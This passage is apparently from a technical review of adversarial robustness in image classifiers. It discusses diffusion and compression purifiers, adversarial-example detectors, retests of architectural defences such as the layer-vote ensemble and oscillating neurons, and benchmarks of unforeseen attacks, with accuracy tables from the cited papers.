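The score depends on what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required an attack to work ten times out of ten, while Lucas and colleagues required it to work once. A spammer who can upload a thousand copies of a picture needs only one success, but someone trying to fool a passing car's camera may get only one chance. If the attacker gets enough tries, a purifier could score lower than it does with its randomness fixed, because an unlucky random draw sometimes makes it misclassify a clean image.

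A defender could reuse the same secret noise for every image, which would make it pointless to submit the same image repeatedly. But the attacker could still submit slightly different images and use the answers to search for one that fools the network.

Lucas and colleagues also found a result that seems to contradict the fixed-randomness tests. When they fixed DiffPure's starting noise, the defense still had 67% accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD attack, compared with 88% for the random version. Switching between just two noise patterns gave 83%. They concluded that most of the robustness came from denoising rather than randomness.

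This is probably because their test was easier to pass. They describe DiffPure's denoising as deterministic and fix only the starting noise, but the standard version adds new noise as it denoises. Liu and colleagues found that a purifier of this kind keeps much of its robustness when the attacker knows only the starting noise. The attack also seems to have been weak, since 88% is nearly DiffPure's accuracy on clean images. The lower scores, 16.8% and 23.7%, are better estimates of what purification achieves without secrecy.

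Liu and colleagues try to raise those scores by training the diffusion model on perturbations that fool the classifier. This makes the purifier better at removing attacks, but it brings back adversarial training, which purification was supposed to avoid.

### Compression models that invent detail

Some purifiers resist attack without any randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Some are trained only to stay close to the original, and their reconstructions tend to lose texture. Others are also trained to make the reconstruction look realistic, so they replace lost detail, such as the leaves on a tree, with plausible detail.

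The attackers had full access and could adapt to the defence. They tried the real gradients, BPDA with a slope of 1, and BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compression. They also tried distorting the reconstruction while ignoring the classifier, and computing gradients at a realism setting other than the one in use. The table gives the lowest accuracy for each model with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, though MRIC faced only the attack with real gradients.

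| Compression | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Hyperprior | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| HiFiC, its realistic counterpart | 11.83 | 6.65 | 1.80 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30 | 8.60 | 4.10 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50 | 21.18 | 7.98 |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |

Realism helped in every comparison. Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented detail covers the attacker's noise and that realistic images are closer to those the classifier was trained on. They argue that gradient masking does not explain the gains. Accuracy falls steadily as the attack budget grows, which is consistent with their argument, but their attacks normally took only ten steps, and longer attacks might lower the scores. Even the best accuracy, 39.00% at 4/255, is below the 46.69% average for adversarially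 trained ImageNet models.

### Rejecting suspicious images

A defender who can't restore an attacked image may still be able to detect and reject it. An attacker who knows about the detector must then fool both it and the classifier, and can do this by adding the detector's score to the attack's loss function. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and bypassed all of them. Many failed even against attackers who did not know about them.

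Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well past the boundary between classes, even though the attacker had ignored the detector. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% with perturbations of up to 0.031.

Feature squeezing compares the predictions for the original and filtered images, so an attacker has to make the two agree. The joint attack by Addad and colleagues produced the chosen wrong label on 99.9% of images without the filter and 98.4% with it, so at least 98.3% got that label both ways. Comparing labels alone would therefore have caught almost none of the attacked images, but Addad and colleagues did not run the actual detector, which also compares the probabilities.

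Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to doubt detectors. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly attacked image x̂ within ε/2 of x, the classifier works as follows:

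1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector can't have given it a wrong label. The argument works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. It has a counterpart in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

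Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Rejection can therefore double the size of the attack a defence withstands, but by this argument it can't increase it much further.

The search in the second step, however, is far too slow for a real network. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. If so, a detector that could be turned into an impossibly good slow classifier is probably less effective than its designers think.

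The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied that classifiers could be far more robust than the best that existed. One detector was reported to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied a classifier with 67% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best existing one. This doesn't prove any of the claims wrong, but most of the detectors had been tested only against attackers who did not adapt to them.

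Results for certified defences fit the theory well. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

### Filters on small networks

Simple filters still appeal to people who run image recognition on cameras and other small devices, where a diffusion model would be too slow. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six filters on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks designed for such devices, and on the larger ResNet-50. Both small networks save computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels.

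The experiment used FGSM on 500 images, and the attacker did not know about the filters. With the smallest perturbation, nominally about an eighth of one brightness step, the best filter restored the correct label for 52.23% of images on ResNet-50, 25.99% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. With larger perturbations, the rate on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%. An attacker who adapted to the filters should do better, so these figures give little support for using filters on any of the three networks.

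Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of the small networks, but EfficientNetB0's result may come from a fault in the test. The attacked images for this network differed from the originals by about 59% of the full brightness range on their image-quality measure, however small the intended perturbation. They attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude the network from their quality comparison. If the network received images on the wrong scale, no filter could have repaired them.

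They also propose using the filters to detect attacks, as in feature squeezing, but their results give little support for this. On EfficientNetB0, the filters lowered accuracy on clean images by 8 to 45 points, so honest users could face many false alarms. For attacked images, they report that filtering rarely restored the correct label, but not how much it changed the prediction. They leave measuring detection rates and testing against adaptive attackers to future work.

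## Whether robustness from architecture alone is real

A network design can look robust because the attack failed for some other reason. Two of the native designs scored about as well on CIFAR-10 as the best adversarially trained network, which reached 73.71% at 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.88% for their vote across layers, and Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% for their oscillating neurons. Both groups ran the attacks on their own designs, and such scores often fall when the models are retested. According to *Auto-ART*, when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, they got lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The native designs have already been tested with a version of AutoAttack, so further testing requires attacks made for each design.

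### Signs that an attack has failed

Published scores are often enough to show that an attack went wrong. A one-step attack such as FGSM shouldn't beat an iterative one such as PGD. The image FGSM produces lies within the budget PGD searches, so if FGSM fools the model on more images, PGD is getting stuck short of the worst case.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since an attacker who has the weights could always ignore them. This applies to attacks that query the model and to adversarial examples that transfer from another network.

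Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test, in which the tester plants adversarial examples and checks whether the attack finds them. The tester replaces the defended network's last layer and trains the new one so that every test image has a differently classified image close by, placed where random guessing won't easily find it. An attack that misses these examples is too weak to show whether the original network is robust.

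These tests can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them doesn't prove that a network is robust.

### The vote across layers, retested

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reasons to trust their gradients. They tested variants of CrossMax, their voting rule, and concluded that it very probably did not mask gradients. They also started from a meaningless image, followed the gradient towards a class with no limit on the change, and got a picture that resembled the class, which would be very unlikely if the gradients were useless.

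Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the public code to train the single-network version of the defence. The larger models that achieved the highest scores were not public. The networks they trained had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results published with the code.

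They first plotted how the loss changes as an image moves towards a known adversarial example or in a random direction at right angles to it. The surface was covered in tall spikes. Holding the network's random shifts and noise constant made it much smoother, although a large dip remained. Averaging over many random draws smoothed the surface at large scale but left small spikes. This may explain why the image-like pictures were misleading, since an attack with no limit travels far enough to follow the overall slope, while an attack limited to 8/255 has to search among the spikes.

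The attack in the original evaluation also found only 60% of the planted examples. If real adversarial examples are as hard to find as planted ones, this attack could make a network with no robustness look about 40% robust.

CrossMax caused much of the trouble. Because it uses the third-highest score for each class, the gradient passes through only a couple of layers' scores, and a small change to the image can change which layers those are. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to give the attacker a moving target, but it can make gradient descent fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful.

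Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, and the network became easier to attack. That alone proved little, because CrossMax might have been a real source of robustness. So they took the adversarial examples they had built against the averaging network and tested them on the original network, which used CrossMax. Many of them fooled it too, which showed that the direct attack had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

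The table shows how accuracy fell as they added further steps, all at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the averaging network, then transfer | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same with EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| A separate attack based on APGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
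| Better of the last two attacks on each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because it took more steps and so handled the randomness better. Accuracy also kept falling as the attack averaged over more random draws, up to about 100, whereas AutoAttack-rand uses 20.

A second team, which later joined the first, initially ran the APGD attack as a separate evaluation. The attack starts with three times the allowed budget, drops to twice that budget, and spends the last 40% of its steps within it. The larger early steps help it get past small spikes. The two attacks were built separately and their results were within about three points of each other, so it is less likely that either result is a fluke. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but the drop on CIFAR-10 is about 50 points.

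The retest also counts against the idea that a network must be robust if attacks on it produce image-like changes. Some of the successful perturbations looked like the wrong class, for instance when a cat became a dog, and others looked like noise. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had image-like perturbations and low robustness. Robust networks often have image-like gradients, but many fragile ones might have them too. Miyato and colleagues show image-like adversarial examples for their oscillating network at 64/255, eight times the usual budget, but these are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

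### The bug in the first attack

The first version of the retest, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero, which made the defence look even worse than it was. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he tried to reproduce the result while tracking the size of each perturbation, and found that the attack had exceeded its stated limit.

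The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round could change its starting image by at most 8/255, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The total change therefore grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After twenty rounds it could reach 160/255, which exceeds the 128/255 that is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square.

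The critics acknowledged the mistake within days and thanked Fort in the corrected version. They now save the adversarial images from their new PGD attack to disk and use a separate program to test them on the original defence. The corrected CIFAR-100 accuracy is 13.6%, up from near zero but still far below the 47.9% measured with AutoAttack.

Fort replies that the critics attacked a small demonstration model. Fort reports that a stronger model, which takes votes from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, scored more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that stayed within the budget, but calls this figure preliminary. Ordinary networks score zero, so the design may provide some real robustness. However, the figure is less than half of what Fort and Lakshminarayanan first reported, and about half of what the best adversarially trained network scored at the time.

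Fort's other reply is that some of the successful attacks fool people too. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience an attacked image of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Most of the audience chose the same classes as the model when given a short list of options. Arguably, a network's answer shouldn't count as an error when the image no longer shows what it was labeled as.

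This is a fair objection to the benchmark, and Bartoldson and colleagues ran into the same problem. But two chosen pictures with a short list of answers are not enough to estimate how often the problem occurs. For their network, invalid images were about 7% of the test set. Even a share several times as large would not make up for the accuracy that the vote across layers lost.

### The oscillating neurons

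No outside team appears to have published an attack on Habibi and colleagues' network, so the evidence comes from their own tests. They ran more of these than most designers do:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 81.81 |
| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 79.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 76.10 |
| AutoAttack-rand, 8/255 | 76.63 |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50, 8/255 | 70.59 |
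| PGD, 100 steps, ℓ2 0.5 | 82.11 |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.52 |

Some of these results are in the expected order. Longer PGD attacks do more damage than shorter ones, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does less damage than AutoAttack-rand.

Adversarial examples built on a ResNet-50, a very different network with no oscillators, fooled the oscillating network more often than attacks that used that network's own gradients, which is the reverse of the expected order. The same happened under the ℓ2 limit. Habibi and colleagues accept that the AutoAttack-rand score is therefore not a worst case.

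Their figures also allow a rough estimate of accuracy against an attacker who tries both methods. AutoAttack-rand lowers accuracy from 86.81% by about 10 points, and the transfer attack lowers it by about 16. Accuracy against both would be between about 60%, if the two attacks succeed on entirely different images, and 70.59%, if the transfer attack succeeds on every image where AutoAttack-rand does.

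Predictive pre-training also appears less beneficial under the transfer attack. Under AutoAttack-rand, it added almost 12 points to the accuracy of AKOrN, the plain oscillating network. Under the transfer attack, it raised accuracy only from 67.05% to 70.59%, and clean accuracy rose by about half as much. Without pre-training, the white-box attack lowers AKOrN's accuracy slightly more than the transfer attack does, as expected. Pre-training may therefore have both made the network more robust and made its gradients less useful to an attacker.

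Habibi and colleagues claim a 5.34-point lead over the purifier DiffPure, which scored 71.29% under the same kind of attack. DiffPure's score later fell to about 46% under better attacks, so a lead over it under AutoAttack-rand is weak evidence of robustness.

### Two coordinates or four

Accuracy falls from 76.63% to 0.03% when each neuron has four coordinates instead of two, which is harder to interpret. Miyato and colleagues found the same effect in a version of AKOrN with an attention layer, whose accuracy fell from 51.56% to zero.

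Habibi and colleagues attribute the difference to tight binding between the neurons, but the update rule suggests another possibility. With the projection step and a step size of 1, a sideways pull of strength p turns an arrow by arctan(p), so a pull of 5 turns it by 79 degrees and a pull of 6 by 81. An arrow with two coordinates can turn only clockwise or anticlockwise. If the pulls are strong, it turns nearly 90 degrees in one of those directions, and a small change to the image hardly affects the turn unless the pull changes sign. The gradient is then close to zero most of the time, much as it is for a filter that rounds pixel values.

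A vector with four coordinates can turn in many directions. If a strong sideways pull changes direction by 10 degrees, the vector's new direction changes by almost 10 degrees too, which gives the attacker a useful gradient.

This explanation would fit two other results from Miyato and colleagues. Accuracy under attack fell to 0.1% without the projection step, when a strong pull drags the arrow towards the pull's own direction, which changes smoothly. Neurons with two coordinates also flickered from one update to the next, as they would if they kept making large jumps. Whether the explanation is right depends on how strong the pulls are in the trained networks. Even if it is right, some of the robustness would be real, because a neuron that ignores small changes is stable against some attacks. Rounding filters have the same kind of stability, but most of it disappeared once attackers replaced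 the missing gradient with an approximate one.

Some evidence suggests that the robustness is real. Fixing the starting state did not lower the score, so randomness can't be the main reason that attacks fail. The pre-trained network also averaged 82.61% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with blur, fog, frost and other ordinary damage, compared with 80.69% for plain AKOrN. These corruptions don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain that result. But they also aren't designed to fool the network, so a good score on them doesn't show that it can resist attacks. A ResNet that Miyato and colleagues trained on noisy images averaged about 75% on similar damage but only 22.3% under AutoAttack.

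Habibi and colleagues make the fairly narrow main claim that substantial robustness can emerge without adversarial training. They have not tested the network on images larger than CIFAR's, and they don't present their comparison with adversarially trained networks as matched.

### The enlarged first layer

Suresh and colleagues ran their main tests with perturbations of only 1/255, on five combinations of network and CIFAR dataset. In four of them, PGD was slightly weaker than FGSM, leaving accuracy 0.4 to 1.3 points higher. In the ordinary versions of the same networks, PGD was always stronger.

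This is one of the warning signs, but a mild one. The loss may be almost linear over such a short distance. A single large step would then be close to the best attack, and PGD could do slightly worse if its step size is poorly chosen. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further three to five points in all five cases.

Their tests of the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets are more informative:

| Budget | FGSM (%) | PGD, 40 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
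|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.00 | 60.23 | 55.23 |
| 2/255 | 40.18 | 36.79 | 27.12 |
| 4/255 | 21.83 | 11.02 | 2.97 |
| 8/255 | 12.35 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

At perturbations of 2/255 and above, stronger attacks lower accuracy more than weaker ones, so the gradients are clearly useful to the attacks. Suresh and colleagues' design therefore probably has the most believable score of the three, but it has no robustness at the standard perturbation budget.

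Suresh and colleagues also plot the loss on attacked images, which is smoother with the new layer and has a single minimum. But these plots vary the network's weights, while an attacker varies the image, so they can't rule out masking. Zhang and colleagues' plots can reveal it.

The benefit also shrinks on harder datasets. At 1/255, the layer raised a ResNet-20's AutoAttack accuracy by about 43 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 24.08% to 28.08% but lowered clean accuracy by almost nine points.

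On full ImageNet, the layer helps only when combined with adversarial training. With one-step adversarial training at 4/255, a network with the layer reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.32% for another team's adversarially trained ResNet-50. The difference is large, but the two training procedures may have differed in other ways.

### What would settle the question

A certificate would settle whether the robustness is real without any attack, and Lipschitz-bounded networks already provide certificates at small budgets. But to cover every change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified radius would have to be about four times the largest at which papers on these networks usually report results. For now, claims of robustness at the standard budget have to rest on failed attacks, including attacks by people who want the defence to fail.

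Existing techniques are enough for several useful tests of the oscillating neurons. The version with a fixed starting state has no randomness, so testers can run the full AutoAttack on it, including the two parts that AutoAttack-rand leaves out. They can also copy the step that exposed CrossMax's weakness, by running the network as designed but computing gradients as if the projection step were missing. This is worth trying because attacks on networks without that step almost always succeed.

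A harder test would transfer adversarial examples from a network more similar to the target than a ResNet-50. Habibi and colleagues have two networks with the same listed settings, one of which scored far lower under attack. Testers could use an attack that works on the weaker network to make adversarial examples, then try them on the stronger one. If these examples fool the stronger network too, its higher score came from a failed attack. If they don't, and the attack also finds nearly all the planted examples, the case for real robustness becomes much stronger.

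The results should also hold across repeated training runs, because if only some runs produce a robust network, it still takes an attack to find out which. Adversarial training brought a small network to 52.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra data. A native design that stayed above that level after a determined outside attack would be a real alternative to adversarial training. The vote across layers is well below it, at about 11% in its public version. The oscillating network is above it so far, but has not yet been tested with such an attack.

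## Whether a defence holds against attacks it was not built for

Most of the scores so far come from attacks that the defender had in mind, with changes to the input limited in a single norm. Advertisers have altered the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to argue that a defence should also resist attacks its designer never saw.

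An attack can be "unseen" in two senses. It may be a new algorithm that searches the same set of allowed changes, as when someone trains a network with PGD and tests it with AutoAttack. Or it may make a change the defender did not plan for, such as a larger perturbation, a perturbation measured in another norm, a rotation, a colour shift, fog, a printed patch, or an image made from scratch by a generative model.

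Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define unforeseen attacks formally in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let S(x) be the set of altered images the defender trains against and T(x) the set the attacker can use. If T(x) lies inside S(x), the worst loss over T(x) can't exceed the worst loss over S(x), whatever algorithm the attacker runs. They call an attack unforeseen only if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more. In that case, the worst loss over S(x) is only a lower bound on the worst loss the attacker can cause.

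They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and tested them with both kinds of unseen attack. In the table, "same budget" means AutoAttack within the limit used in training. In each later column, the attacker can use either the kind of change used in training or the new one. Warping (the StAdv attack) moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Accuracy (%) after training on | Clean | Same budget | ℓ∞ 12/255 | ℓ2 1.0 | Warping | Recolouring | Any of these |
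|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 47.47 | 2.48 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 66.52 | 0.33 |

Adversarial training holds up well against new attack algorithms that make the same kind of change to an image. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three percentage points of accuracy when Croce and Hein attacked it with AutoAttack. The main exception is training on one-step attacks. Results vary when the attacker changes images in ways not used in training. Recolouring added almost nothing to the attacker's success, but slight warping left hardly any images correctly classified.

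### Why one norm does not cover another

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by up to the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, while an ℓ2 attacker can shift it by up to the budget times the square root of the sum of squared weights. Many small weights therefore make the classifier vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attacker, and a few large weights make it vulnerable to an ℓ2 attacker.

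The earlier adversarial training example had 3,072 weak inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and one strong input with a weight of 2. The next table gives the score for the correct class, which must stay above zero.

| Evidence used | No attack | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inputs only | 0.61 | −0.35 | 0.34 |
| Strong input only | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.40 |
| Both | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

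Training against ℓ∞ attacks moves the classifier from the first row towards the second, where the ℓ2 attacker can put the whole budget into the one input that matters. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the ℓ∞ box has a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, so even perfect robustness in the box gives no guarantee for most ℓ2 changes of length 0.5.

The classifier in the last row withstands either attack, so robustness to one norm need not conflict with robustness to another. But in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some pairs of attacks, no classifier can withstand both. In their setting, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature.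 An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature to that of the other class.

When the ℓ1 attacker alters an example labelled +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker alters one labelled −1, the strong feature is usually −1 in both altered examples and the weak features average +η. The two altered examples come from the same distribution, so a classifier can only gain accuracy on one by losing it on the other. Its average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%, the same as random guessing. With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.05, the weak features alone would give 99.7% accuracy on unaltered examples.

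Tramèr and Boneh also trained MNIST networks against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together and got only about 50% accuracy. They attribute this to gradient masking during training, so the result doesn't directly demonstrate the theorem.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) finds a similar conflict between robustness to colour changes and robustness to small pixel changes. To separate two classes by a margin C, the gradient of the loss needs a large enough component along some useful direction u. The shortest gradient that works has length C/‖u‖. If the network must also ignore all colour changes, the gradient can use only the part of u perpendicular to the colour directions. When u lies at 30 degrees to those directions, that part is half as long as u, so the gradient must be twice as long and a small ℓ2 attack can raise the loss twice as much. The argument covers only very small changes and assumes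 that the network ignores colour changes completely, which a robust network does not need to do.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from attacks that defenders agree not to train on. The 2020 version used ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. These are worst-case versions of ordinary image damage. The snow attack places flakes at random, then uses gradients to choose their intensity and direction. The resulting snow can be lighter than heavy random snow and still do more harm.

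They adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their score is a network's accuracy divided by the best accuracy achieved by training on the attack itself, multiplied by 100, so it is not a percentage of images. The table shows the results of raising the ℓ∞ budget in training.

| ℓ∞ budget in training | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
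| Clean accuracy (%) | 86.7 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| Score against ℓ∞ | 7.3 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Average score, six unforeseen attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Training on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 helps against all the attacks. Beyond 8/255, the network keeps improving against ℓ∞ attacks up to 16/255 but gets worse against the others. Testing with only ℓ∞ attacks would miss this decline. Training on ℓ2 changes does better, with a best average of 50.7.

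Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the benchmark in 2023 under the same title, with 19 attacks and all 1,000 classes. The main score is now plain average accuracy across eight of the attacks. The additions include wood-grain rings, coloured polygons and adversarial pixelation.

| Network and training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ 4/255 (%) | Eight unforeseen attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
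| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 5.0 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, self-supervised | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but for the two ResNet-50s in the table, its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, on which the ℓ2 network scores 39.7% and the ℓ∞ network 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the ℓ2 network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞ network 10.4%.

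The last two rows are more surprising, because neither network saw an adversarial example in training. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. It beats the adversarially trained ViT-base overall, but the two networks mostly do well against different attacks. DINOv2 gets 46.2% against the coloured polygons, where the ViT-base gets 8.1%, but only 14.3% against the JPEG attack, where the ViT-base gets 52.6%.

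*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. It scores each network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Every defence therefore had an accuracy of about 3% or less against at least one attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Warping was the hardest attack to resist. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and larger networks often did worse than small ones, the reverse of the usual finding for a single norm.

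Xie and colleagues (2026) made the most recent broad comparison, which covers nine kinds of attack. However, they trained their network on every kind they tested, so their results measure how well it handles many known attacks and give little evidence about unforeseen ones.

### Training for more than one attack

The obvious remedy is to train on several norms at once. Kang and colleagues attacked each training image under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. This doubled the computation and raised the best average score on unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9.

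The top network on *MultiRobustBench*, which scored 67.76, was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together and used extra data. The same method scored 63.54 without the extra data. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks alone, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.44 and had higher clean accuracy than either. Extra data seems to have helped about as much as training on the additional norms.

Perceptual adversarial training, introduced by Laidlaw and colleagues, replaces the norm with an estimate of how different two images look to a person, computed by comparing the internal activations they produce in a trained network. A small warp counts as a small change even if it alters many pixel values, so training covers it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal report that on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 64.5% accuracy under warping and 27.8% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping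 and recolouring. Clean accuracy was only 71.6%, and accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 28.7%. Under the strongest perceptual attack, limited to half the distance used in training, accuracy was just 9.8%, so the network had not really learned to resist the changes it trained on.

Their own remedy, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂, over all x′ and x″ in S(x)

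Here h(x) is the network's list of features or class scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary adversarial loss is low when every allowed version of a cat is labelled "cat". The penalty is low only when those versions also produce nearly the same features. The paper's theorem limits the extra loss on unforeseen attacks to a constant times the feature variation over T. The defender can only reduce the variation over S, so the method relies on a link between the two variations. The paper proves a link for linear features and pairs of norms, and measurements on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks are consistent with a link for ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

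For the ℓ∞ network in the first table, the penalty raised accuracy against any of the attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%. Accuracy at the training budget rose slightly, but clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. Combined with perceptual training at a smaller distance, the penalty raised accuracy against the attacker's choice of four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Most of that gain came between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, where accuracy under warping jumped from 9.4% to 44.9%. The jump could be real, but it needs testing against a stronger warping attack before anyone relies on it.

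Xie and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by giving different attacks different parts of the network. Pixel-level attacks put most of their energy into high frequencies and colour attacks into low ones. Their method, TaFD, works in three steps:

1. During training, group the known attacks by their frequency patterns, into six groups by default.
2. Train a small classifier to guess the group from the image.
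3. At several layers, filter the frequencies in a way learned for that group and send the result to a set of weights reserved for it.

The table compares it with two other methods on CIFAR-100, all trained on the same seven attacks. ACE is one of the five colour attacks, and RAMP is an earlier method for balancing several norms.

| Method | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | ℓ2 0.5 (%) | ACE (%) | Average of seven (%) |
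|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the losses | 73.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

TaFD has the best average and clean accuracy, but its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks is only slightly more than half of RAMP's. On a reduced ImageNet with the same network design, an older multi-attack method scored 14.1%, compared with 12.2% for TaFD.

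An attacker can also target the routing. When Xie and colleagues tested this, they fooled the small classifier almost completely for some attacks, yet the network's accuracy did not fall. They explain that a perturbation becomes much less effective when it is reshaped to look like another group. But their attack may have been weaker simply because they designed it to meet two goals at once. It is unknown how TaFD would route an attack unlike any of its groups.

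In tests on CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, a method of varying the training images, to ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255. Accuracy on unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix without adversarial training reached only 15.0% on unforeseen attacks.

### Purifiers, certificates and native designs

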